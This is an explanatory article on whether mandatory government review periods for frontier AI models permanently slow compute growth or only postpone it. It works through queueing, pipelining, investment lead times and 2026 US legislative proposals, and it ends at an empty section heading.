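# Do fixed approval delays slow the growth of AI scaling, or only postpone it?

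## Two things a review period could do to AI progress

Approval regulation requires a company to get clearance from a public authority before it may make or sell a product. Governments apply it to drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and American lawmakers have begun to propose it for the most capable AI models. The review period is the time a developer must wait for a decision. A single three-month wait delays one model by about three months, but each later model must also wait, and these delays may or may not add up. If they add up, progress itself becomes slower; otherwise, every advance comes three months late and AI develops as it would have without the rule.

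### Training runs and the frontier

Developers make a large AI model through a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process a huge body of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Researchers measure the size of a training run in compute, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time or, when a number is needed, the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a model.

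Developers advance the frontier in generations, each trained with much more compute than the last. The step size, m, is the factor by which compute increases from one generation to the next, and the gap, T, is the time between generations when there is no review. Together they determine the growth rate, the factor by which frontier compute multiplies each year. A fivefold step every 12 months gives growth of 5x a year. The same step every 18 months gives only about 2.9x a year, because each year then contains two thirds of a step. So anything that lengthens the gap without enlarging the step lowers the growth rate.

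Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in 2024 that the compute used in frontier training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, since better algorithms and data also improve models without more compute. But it can be measured, and the effect of a delay is calculated the same way for anything that grows by a steady factor.

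### Level and growth rate

On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. A quantity that grows 5x every year therefore appears as a straight line. The line's height at a given date shows the quantity's level, and its slope shows the growth rate.

A world without reviews and a world with them can be drawn as two lines. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag, meaning how many months later the delayed world reaches a given level. The vertical distance represents a ratio, the delayed frontier's compute as a share of what it would have been without reviews. If the lines are parallel, the two worlds have the same growth rate and differ only in level, so both distances stay constant. If the delayed line is flatter, both distances widen for as long as the lines continue.

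An ordinary chart, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts, is misleading here because it shows a constant delay as a widening gap. Suppose the frontier starts at 1 unit of compute and grows 5x a year, and a delay holds it exactly three months behind. The shortfall is about 1.7 units after one year and about 1,035 units after five. On both dates, the lag is three months and the delayed frontier has 67% of the compute it would have had without the delay.

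### Five years with a three-month review

For illustration, assume the frontier grows 5x a year, with a new generation every 12 months, and that regulation adds a three-month review (D = 3 months) to every generation. These figures are not published estimates. Whether the review slows growth or only postpones it depends on what the developer does during those three months.

Suppose the developer keeps working while officials review a model. Engineers then finish the next model on the same date as they would have without the review. Each model waits three months for its own review but not for the reviews of earlier models, so the whole curve shifts three months to the right.

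Suppose instead that a developer cannot start work on its next model until it receives the decision on the last one. Each cycle then takes 15 months, with three months of waiting followed by twelve of work. If the step size stays the same, the developer still gets only a fivefold increase per cycle.

| Generation | Compute (start = 1) | Month reached with no review | Month reached if the curve shifts | Month reached if the cycle stretches |
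|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| 3 | 125 | 36 | 39 | 45 |
| 4 | 625 | 48 | 51 | 60 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 60 | 63 | 75 |

With a shifted curve, the frontier at the five-year mark stands where it would have stood three months earlier. Three months is a quarter of a year, so the delayed frontier has 5^(−0.25) of the compute it would otherwise have had, or about 67%. (That figure comes from the smooth trend line through the generations. If models arrive in sudden jumps, the delayed world sits a whole generation behind for three months of each year and level with the other world for the remaining nine.)

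If reviews stretch the cycle to 15 months, a year contains 12/15 of a generation, and growth falls from 5x a year to 5^(12/15), or about 3.6x. Five years contain four generations instead of five. The frontier reaches 625 units at month 60 instead of month 48, so it is 12 months behind and has 20% of the compute it would have had without reviews. The delay is longer when measured by generation instead of by date. The fifth generation arrives 15 months late because it comes after five reviews.

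The gap between the two cases grows over time. After ten years, the shifted frontier is still three months behind, at 67% of the level it would have reached without the delay. The stretched frontier is 24 months behind, at 4%.

So the test is whether the lag, measured in months, stays constant or keeps growing. (It could also shrink if developers speed up after a delay.) The growth rate over a short period is a poor substitute for this test. In the first year after the rule begins, the shifted frontier stands still for three months and then climbs at its old pace, so it grows about 3.3x. The stretched frontier grows about 3.6x. An observer with one year of data would see growth fall in both cases, and fall further in the case where the slowdown is temporary. From the second year on, the shifted frontier grows 5x a year again, while the stretched frontier remains below that rate.

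The two kinds of delay look the same in the table's first row, too, because both bring the first generation out at month 15. At the second generation they differ by only three months, which is no more than the normal variation in when companies finish their models. By the fifth generation they differ by a year.

### Where in a model's life the review falls

What a developer can do while it waits depends on what the rule forbids, and a rule can apply at three points, or gates.

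A gate before training delays the large run, and everything anyone would learn from it, until the decision. In the meantime, the developer can still plan, collect data and try out ideas on small models.

A gate before internal use applies after the training run and keeps the company's own staff from using the new model until they receive a decision. AI developers use their models to write code and run experiments, including for the next model, so during the wait they would have to do that work with the older model.

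A review required before release delays access only for customers and the public. During the review, the company loses revenue and outside feedback, but it can still use the model in-house, including for its research.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of approval regulation, puts gates at slightly different points: training, release of model weights, and access through an API. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. An API lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. The last two gates both count as release here, so the list has no separate gate for use inside the company.

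Existing regulators can require one product to pass through several stages. Mark and Scher point out that a nuclear developer in the United States needs permission to construct a reactor and a licence to operate it, and that a drug goes through preclinical research, clinical research and agency review before it reaches the market. A similar scheme for AI could delay the same model more than once. Waits of three months before training and three before release would total six months, though the two waits may not have the same effect on the model's successor. Mark and Scher also warn that administrative procedure may be too slow for a field that moves this fast.

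### What the American schemes would require

None of the main federal schemes proposed in 2026 requires a developer to get approval before starting a training run. Nearly all of them apply at release, and they differ in whether the developer has to wait.

The review period that the US government has already adopted is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to design a framework for early government access to "covered frontier models". These are models whose skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence passes a threshold, as determined by the director of the National Security Agency. A participating developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other trusted partners. This section of the order expressly gives agencies no authority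 to require a licence or permit to develop or release a model.

The length of the review period was in dispute while officials drafted the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry pushed for 14. The worked example uses a delay of three months, which matches the 90-day limit.

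A 30-day access window can also delay a launch by less than 30 days. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the window is a maximum, that the order does not require companies to wait until it ends, and that government testers could work while companies run their usual pre-launch safety tests. If the two sets of tests overlap completely, the review adds no delay.

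The government may be stricter in practice than the text of the order. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about the order on August 4, 2026, and *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) describes the government's handling of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI as haphazard. This is the opposition's account, but *The strongest AI bills yet*, by the journalists Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), likewise treats the administration's current approach as effectively requiring approval before release.

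A Senate bill blocked in September 2026 would have required a somewhat longer window, with access 45 days before release. Suppose, as an upper limit, that every day of access became a day of waiting, and that generations come 12 months apart. If the wait only shifted the frontier later, the frontier would have about 87% of the compute it would otherwise have had with a 30-day window, and about 82% with a 45-day window. If the wait instead lengthened the time between generations, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 4.4x with 30 days and about 4.2x with 45, and after five years the frontier would be between four and seven months behind.

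Three bills from the end of 2026 would go beyond access. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would come closest to licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

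The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as covering internal deployment. Government evaluators would test models before they are deployed internally or externally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months, when a developer on a 12-month cycle would be halfway through its second new generation.

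| Scheme | Where it applies | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Before release to trusted partners; voluntary | Up to 30 days of access |
| Senate bill blocked in September 2026 | Before release | Access 45 days ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Before release; approval required | No figure in Hashim and colleagues' account |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests before internal use and before release | No figure in the sponsors' announcement |

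Members of Congress had already proposed requiring approval before release. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have kept an advanced system out of interstate commerce until it met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that three senators, in separate talks in September 2026, were working on a bill to let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators had not published any text.

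A rule that gives no number of days may still have a fixed maximum delay if the law sets a deadline for the reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on one such plan, under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute objects that this review would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The deadline would still limit D, however. Under an approval rule without a deadline, D is however long the regulator takes, and a backlog would lengthen it.

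Two proposals would affect training itself without using a review period. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would halt advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist, as reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). This would be a single pause of unknown length, whereas a review period recurs with each model. The SAFE AI draft, according to Hashim and colleagues, would let CAISI require companies to keep within limits on the inputs to development or "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." A binding limit on growth would slow progress directly, whether or not the developer also had to wait for approval of each model.

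## The view that approval delays only shift the frontier back by a constant time

An approval rule delays training runs, but it does not directly stop companies from making chips, raising money or finding better methods. These activities make each run larger and more effective than the last. If they continue at their usual pace, a D-month wait for approval postpones each run by D months without otherwise changing it. Every run is postponed by the same amount, so the time between runs does not change.

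The shift is constant only if the waits are equally long. If the first run waited three months and the second five, the gap between them would grow by two months. So if the developer applies for approval on the dates when it would otherwise have started its runs, the lag grows only when each wait is longer than the one before.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes a constant lag as one of two simplified models of what happens when a leading lab temporarily stops doing larger training runs. In this model, progress resumes at its old rate, and a pause of length t sets capabilities back by t. In the other model, the lab catches up to where it would have been. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. If so, a single pause would set capabilities back by at most t.

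When every generation needs its own review, the total delay is harder to keep constant, because the waits could add up and leave the fifth generation five review periods late. To prevent this, the developer has to keep applying on the old schedule while the regulator is still reviewing its earlier applications.

### Several applications at once

Pipelining means working on several generations at once, each at a different stage. Suppose a developer starts a training run every two months, and a new rule requires a six-month review before each run. The developer applies for each review on the date it would otherwise have started the run.

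| Run | Month of application | Month the run starts | Applications under review after this one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 14 | 3 |

No run starts in the first six months. After that, one starts every two months, as before the rule, and three applications are always under review. By Little's law in queueing theory, the number under review equals the length of the review divided by the time between applications, here 6/2 = 3. A longer review would increase the number of applications under review without changing how often runs start.

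Only the paperwork overlaps, so the developer needs enough staff to handle three applications at once but does not need three times as many chips. The regulator needs enough staff to review three applications from each developer.

The developer also has to plan each run with less information. It applies for run 4 in month 6, just as run 1 begins. Without the rule, run 1 would have begun six months earlier, and the developer could have used what it learned from that run to design run 4. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving a maximum size and a set of safeguards, and letting the developer change the rest of the design during the review. Pipelining does not work if the developer needs the results of the previous run before it can draft an application.

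### Preparing during the review

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when the project finishes. A delay to any of these tasks delays the whole project, while other tasks can run somewhat late without affecting the finish date.

Before a large training run, a developer has to get a data centre ready, prepare the training data and test its methods in small experiments. If it can apply for approval with P months of this work left, and the review takes D months, the run starts after P or D months, whichever is longer. The review delays the run only if it outlasts the remaining preparation, and only by the difference. With five months of preparation left, a three-month review causes no delay, a six-month review delays the run by one month, and a 12-month review delays it by seven.

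Building a data centre can take longer than any of these reviews. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the lead time. But a data centre is used for many training runs, and only the first can be reviewed while the data centre is being built.

For later runs on the same chips, the review can overlap with the previous run. The chips are in use until that run ends, so a developer who applies early enough loses no time. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that training for longer than about nine months makes little economic sense. During a nine-month run, a regulator could complete a three-month or six-month review of the next run.

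All this assumes that the regulator can judge a plan. A review before release requires the finished model, so the developer can overlap it only with work on that model that comes after training, such as its own safety tests and launch preparations. A June 2026 OpenAI plan, which the Institute for Security and Technology examined, explicitly says companies could share a model with outside evaluators and testing partners before or during the government's evaluation. Even if the whole review delays the release, engineers can spend that time training the next model.

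### Gan's model of a late start

A delay could also grow by itself, because AI models help with AI research and a company whose models arrive late does its research with weaker tools. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a mathematical model in which better AI speeds up research but a single delay does not grow in this way.

Gan models one frontier lab that divides its compute among serving customers, making AI more capable, and making it safer. Total compute grows at a steady rate regardless of the rule, doubling every six months in Gan's main scenario.

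Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering. At 1, it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The speed of progress is

speed = p(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research, so xK is the compute for that research. The exponent ε determines how much faster research goes with more compute. Gan sets it to 1/2, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The factor p(F) is the productivity of research when the lab uses a model of capability F. In the scenario, research is ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0 with the same compute.

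*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project for regulating AI development, gives a worked example in which a lab that always devotes half of its compute to capability research gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgments rather than estimates, but the next result does not depend on them.

Suppose the lab starts τ months late. Its total compute has meanwhile grown by a factor of e^(Gτ), where G is the growth rate of compute. If the lab divides its research share by the same factor, it has exactly as much research compute at each stage as it would have had with an on-time start:

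x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)

The left side is the late lab's research compute u months after it starts, and the right side is the on-time lab's at the same stage. The original research share is x₀. Gan calls this equation the replay identity. Both labs start with the same capability and research compute, so they progress at the same speed and stay equal at every later stage. The late lab therefore reaches every capability level exactly τ months after the on-time lab.

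| Months late | Total compute at the start, relative to an on-time start | Share needed for capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 50% |
| 3 | 1.4x | 35% |
| 6 | 2x | 25% |
| 12 | 4x | 12.5% |

After a year's delay, the lab needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow the original path. It can use the other seven eighths to serve customers or do safety research. If it keeps using half for capability research, it progresses faster than on the original path and the lag shrinks.

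The feedback from better AI to faster research does not increase the lag, because it is delayed by the same amount as everything else. When the late lab reaches F = 0.5, it does research with a model of that capability, just as the on-time lab did τ months earlier. This holds for any p(F), provided the lab is allowed to use its newest model for research.

However, Gan's identity covers one late start, while an approval rule could delay every generation. The identity shows that each delay stays the same size, but the delays add up if the lab has to stop capability research during every review.

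Another important assumption is that the rule has no effect on the growth of compute. Gan lists this first among the limits of the analysis. A lab might buy more chips to regain its speed, or fewer if the delays made AI less profitable.

### When applications arrive faster than decisions

So far, D has been a fixed number. In practice, the regulator has limited staff, and applications may wait before anyone starts to review them.

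The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each applies every two months, the regulator receives 30 applications a year. If each review takes six months, the regulator must have 15 under way at a time to keep up. With staff for only ten at a time, it can complete 20 reviews a year, and the backlog grows by ten a year.

| Time since the rule began | Applications received | Waiting for a review to start | Time from a new application to a decision |
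|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 10 | 12 months |
| 2 years | 60 | 20 | 18 months |
| 3 years | 90 | 30 | 24 months |

Each review still takes six months, but the total wait grows by six months every year. A developer that applies every two months waits a month longer each time, so its runs start three months apart instead of two. Pipelining cannot prevent this, because the regulator's capacity now limits how many runs can start. If frontier generations slowed in the same proportion, growth would fall from 5x a year to about 2.9x.

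Waits can become long even when the regulator has enough capacity on average, because applications arrive irregularly. In a standard queueing model with one reviewing team and random arrivals and review times, the average time to a decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals). For a team that can decide 20 cases a year, this is about five weeks with 10 applications a year, six months with 18 and a full year with 19. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the average wait levels off, so the lag is longer but still constant. It keeps growing only if the regulator continues to fall behind.

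The number of applications a regulator receives depends largely on which models the rule covers. Some rules use a compute threshold, which covers every model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. As AI companies use more compute, more models cross a fixed threshold.

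Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed various training compute thresholds. They projected the total compute for AI, estimated how much of it would go to training, and divided that among models of different sizes in line with past patterns. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 operations (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (90% interval 45 to 148). They also expect the number of new models crossing each threshold to rise every year.

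Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. That implies an average of 68 new models a year, with the total almost doubling each year. The 2030 figure would be 61 with slower investment and fewer leading developers, or 528 with much faster investment spread among more developers. If every model above this threshold needed approval, the regulator would have to roughly double its capacity each year under the central projection to keep the wait constant.

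One regulator could receive fewer or more applications than these counts. They include models from around the world, some of which companies might never offer in the regulator's jurisdiction. But Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, as one model. A rule that required a review of each released version could produce many more applications.

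A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the number of models needing approval each year much steadier. Suppose a rule covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify through 2028. A regulator able to decide 20 cases a year could usually keep up, although the forecast's 90% interval extends to 35. Even under a broader rule, the regulator could review these models first, since they matter most for the pace of the frontier, and let the backlog build up among smaller ones.

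The US government does not yet have much capacity to review AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes the division that assesses new models as tiny and without a permanent leader. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute expects the main difficulty to be the cost of experts whom AI companies also want to hire, since testing finished models takes relatively little compute.

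Under OpenAI's plan, developers would not have to wait past the deadline, so the delay would stay limited even if the center were overwhelmed. As an alternative to automatic permission, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension, which would lengthen the maximum wait but still cap it.

Outside experts could help but might also add a step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in government-funded research centres as independent assessors under the June 2026 executive order, and acknowledges that this would take extra time. If the extra step always took a month and the centres had enough staff, it would add a month to the lag without affecting the growth rate.

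### One application at a time

A regulator could also limit its workload by reviewing only one application per company at a time. Five developers would then have at most five open applications, and the regulator in the example has capacity for ten reviews. But the limit would prevent pipelining. A developer that used to start a run every two months could start one only every six months, because it would have to wait for a decision on each application before submitting the next.

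In general, the gap between a company's runs becomes the review period or its usual gap, whichever is longer. If a company needs approval for only one run a year, its lag stays constant when reviews take three or six months and grows only when they take more than 12. A company with many runs above the threshold has to choose among them and could prioritize the largest. The frontier might then advance at its old pace while the company did fewer of the medium-sized runs that help it decide what to try next.

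A stricter rule might bar a developer from applying for a new run until the previous one had finished. Each cycle would then last at least as long as the review and the run combined. With a six-month review and a nine-month run, the developer could start at most one run every 15 months, even if everything else were ready sooner.

### Idle chips and delayed revenue

A developer that has its chips ready before it gets approval pays for equipment it cannot use as planned. If a data centre costs $10 billion and its equipment lasts four years, three idle months would waste about $625 million of the data centre's value. In Epoch AI's central projection, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and the same wait would waste $12.5 billion.

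The AI Futures Project suggests that companies prevented from using their chips to develop frontier models could use them to serve customers with existing models or do safety research, instead of leaving them idle. Serving customers would recover some of the cost if there were enough demand.

Permanently wasting some compute does not necessarily reduce the growth rate. Suppose waiting always wastes a fifth of the compute a developer buys, but the developer's spending grows as it would have without the rule. If the frontier grows 5x a year, each run is 20% smaller than it would have been but still five times as large as the one a year earlier. At that rate, the frontier makes up a 20% shortfall in about 1.7 months, so the waste adds that much to the lag only once.

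It is less certain that spending would keep growing at the old rate. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recoup much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits fall, and that each week of delay shortens this period.

A delay cuts into the most profitable part of a model's life if it affects one company and not its rivals. If a model would have led the market for 12 months and its release is three months late, only nine months remain. If every developer waits equally long, the competing models also arrive three months later, and the company still gets its 12 months, though it must finance its costs for longer. Uneven delays, for example when foreign competitors need no approval, could leave a company with less money for its next data centre, in which case the approval rule would affect the growth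 of compute.

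## The view that approval delays lower the growth rate

A fixed review slows growth if a developer cannot start on one generation of models until it has finished the last one and received approval for it, a condition called serial dependence. The developer then cannot file an application early or prepare the next generation while it waits, so each review adds its full length to the time between generations.

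Without reviews, compute grows by a factor of m every T months. With them, the same step takes T + D months. In logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition, the growth rates are

without review: ln m / T

with review: ln m / (T + D)

These are the slopes of the two lines on a logarithmic chart. Dividing the second by the first gives T/(T + D), the share of the growth rate that remains. The step size cancels out, so the loss depends only on the length of the review relative to the gap between generations. The table applies this simple model to a three-month review and a frontier that would otherwise grow 5x a year.

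| Gap without review | Share of growth that survives | Growth per year with review | Lag after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 89% | 4.2x | 7 months |
| 12 months | 80% | 3.6x | 12 months |
| 6 months | 67% | 2.9x | 20 months |
| 3 months | 50% | 2.2x | 30 months |

The shares apply to the slope of growth on a log scale, so keeping 80% of 5x annual growth means growing 5^0.8, or about 3.6x, a year, not 4x. The same review slows growth more when model generations are closer together, because the developer has to wait more often. In five years, a developer with 24 months between generations goes through about two reviews, while one with three months between them goes through ten.

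### Why overlapping runs do not help

A developer that needs the results of one run to plan the next can still start runs more often, but the extra runs do not speed up the sequence of dependent runs.

Suppose each run needs the results of an earlier run, which arrive 15 months after that run starts, following 12 months of work and three of review. The developer starts a new run every three months. The run that starts in month 15 can use the results of the run from month 0, but not those of the run from month 3, which arrive in month 18. The runs therefore form five interleaved families, each with a new run every 15 months.

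| Family | First run (compute = 1) | Second run (compute = 5) | Third run (compute = 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | Month 15 | Month 30 |
| 2 | Month 3 | Month 18 | Month 33 |
| 3 | Month 6 | Month 21 | Month 36 |
| 4 | Month 9 | Month 24 | Month 39 |
| 5 | Month 12 | Month 27 | Month 42 |

The developer starts four runs a year, but its largest run still takes 15 months to grow fivefold, as it would with one family. If the developer made each run about 1.4 times as large as the one before, its largest run would grow in smaller, more frequent steps, but at the same average rate. The extra families let the developer try several designs, but they compete for the same chips.

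Computer processors have the same limit. A processor splits each instruction into stages and works on several instructions at once. Suppose an addition takes four clock cycles and the processor can start a new one every cycle. It then finishes 100 independent additions in 103 cycles. If each addition needs the total from the previous one, the processor can start only one every four cycles, and the 100 additions take 400 cycles.

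AI development is less strictly sequential than this, and estimates of the same delay's effect vary widely with what developers can do while they wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

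Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, adds up the waits. He assumes that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations and that nothing useful happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, which he considers far too little. By the same method, six waits of 60 days would come to 360 days.

The delay is much shorter if research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a simulation of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait for each model delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Researchers kept working with the best model already in use, which limited the delay. Delaying the start of a large training run may matter even less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We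 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that delaying one such run by six weeks, without stopping research, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

These results weaken the case for a strict chain in research. Funding may still form one if developers cannot pay for the next generation until the previous one has earned money.

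### Investors who wait for returns

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because investors pay for it in stages. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much it would return. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre already cost nearly $10 billion. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

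Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to scale up in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold each. Investors would fund one step, wait until customers were using the new models, and look at the returns before deciding on the next.

The stages also get longer because larger projects have longer lead times (the time from planning a new model to deploying it). A lab can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a larger project requires new buildings and power plants, and eventually new chip factories.

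| What the project requires | Lab's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
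| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in compute. In 2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and this stock was growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would arrive around 2035. The delay reaches about five years because each stage starts later than it would have and also takes longer. Growth from 2025 to 2035 would average roughly 1.5x a year.

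The projection is for a lab's total compute, but training runs can grow faster than the total for a while if they get a larger share of it. Edelman and Ho thought labs might keep enlarging their training runs 5x a year this way for another one or two years. They were also unsure how fast lead times grow. Their main estimate is about a year per tenfold increase, but when they discuss uncertainty they start from eight months and say it could be only four.

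Investors might not have to wait for deployment, either. Edelman and Ho suggest that investors could estimate a model's worth earlier by using better benchmarks, or formulas relating compute to economic productivity. Companies can also build faster. xAI finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Robots or a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could speed up construction further.

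Builders can also apply for permits before they have funding, so that they wait for both at once. This could save a lot of time, since environmental reviews under the US National Environmental Policy Act took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Edelman and Ho expect shorter reviews in the current political climate. They also note that very large data centres consist of several buildings, and that working on some of them in parallel could shorten the lead time. This would save less time if the developer wanted to learn from the first buildings before starting others.

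Spending by the leading labs does not yet show the slowdown. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI's rate is higher than the 2.2x in the lead-time projection. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that, across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. But the projection's longest lead times are for projects much larger than most of those now in use, so these figures do not show whether growth will slow later.

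Even a review before release could slow growth, according to the lead-time argument, although that argument is not about approval rules. Suppose investors fund a tenfold increase in compute every 24 months and insist on seeing revenue from each increase before they pay for the next. Compute then grows about 3.2x a year. A three-month release review would lengthen the time between increases to 27 months and reduce growth to about 2.8x a year, even if engineers kept working during it. The review would not have to delay the next investment if the developer could convince investors with test results from the unreleased model.

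A legal review period also differs from a lead time because it does not get longer as models get larger. If lead times lengthen with each stage, the growth rate falls each time and the line on the logarithmic chart keeps bending downwards, whereas a fixed review lowers the line's slope only once. If lead times do lengthen, the same review also has less effect over time. Adding three months to a 24-month stage reduces the growth rate to 89% of what it would be without the review, but adding three months to a 48-month stage reduces it only to 94%.

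### Taking bigger steps

The formula assumes a constant step size. A developer with a 15-month cycle could make each run 7.5 times as large as the last, rather than five times, and the frontier would still grow 5x a year. In general, the developer has to raise its step from m to m^((T + D)/T) to make up for a review of length D.

| Gap without review | Usual step at 5x a year | Step needed with a three-month review |
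|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 25x | 37x |
| 12 months | 5x | 7.5x |
| 6 months | 2.2x | 3.3x |
| 3 months | 1.5x | 2.2x |

A developer may make up for the delay without special effort. If the total computing power of its chips grows 5x a year regardless of the rule, it has 7.5 times as much after 15 months and can use all of it for the next run. The frontier then advances in larger, less frequent jumps, but at the old average rate.

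A rule can encourage developers to do this. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Staff could use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended, but the developer could continue to train it. annawang decided against also blocking the training of the next checkpoint during the wait, because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better methods would accumulate until training resumed.

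Developers have already taken steps larger than 7.5x. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 in 2022, and that the leading models trained in 2024 took perhaps 3 × 10^26. It also describes a data centre planned for 2026 with enough chips for a run of about 4 × 10^27. The steps are roughly 15x and 13x, each over two years. If each step took three months longer, developers would need steps of about 20x to maintain the same growth rate.

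So a review lowers the growth rate only if something prevents the developer from taking the larger step. A loose limit on step size might have no effect. Suppose a developer normally takes fivefold steps every 12 months but could take steps of up to tenfold if necessary. With the larger steps, it could still grow 5x a year despite a review of up to about five months. With a 12-month review, tenfold steps would come every 24 months and growth would fall to 3.2x a year.

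A developer can put more compute into a run by training for longer or by using more computing power at once. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs will probably reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. When each generation depends on the one before, a longer run also delays the next generation. For a larger step, the developer therefore needs more or better chips and the money to pay for them.

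### Whether investors limit the step

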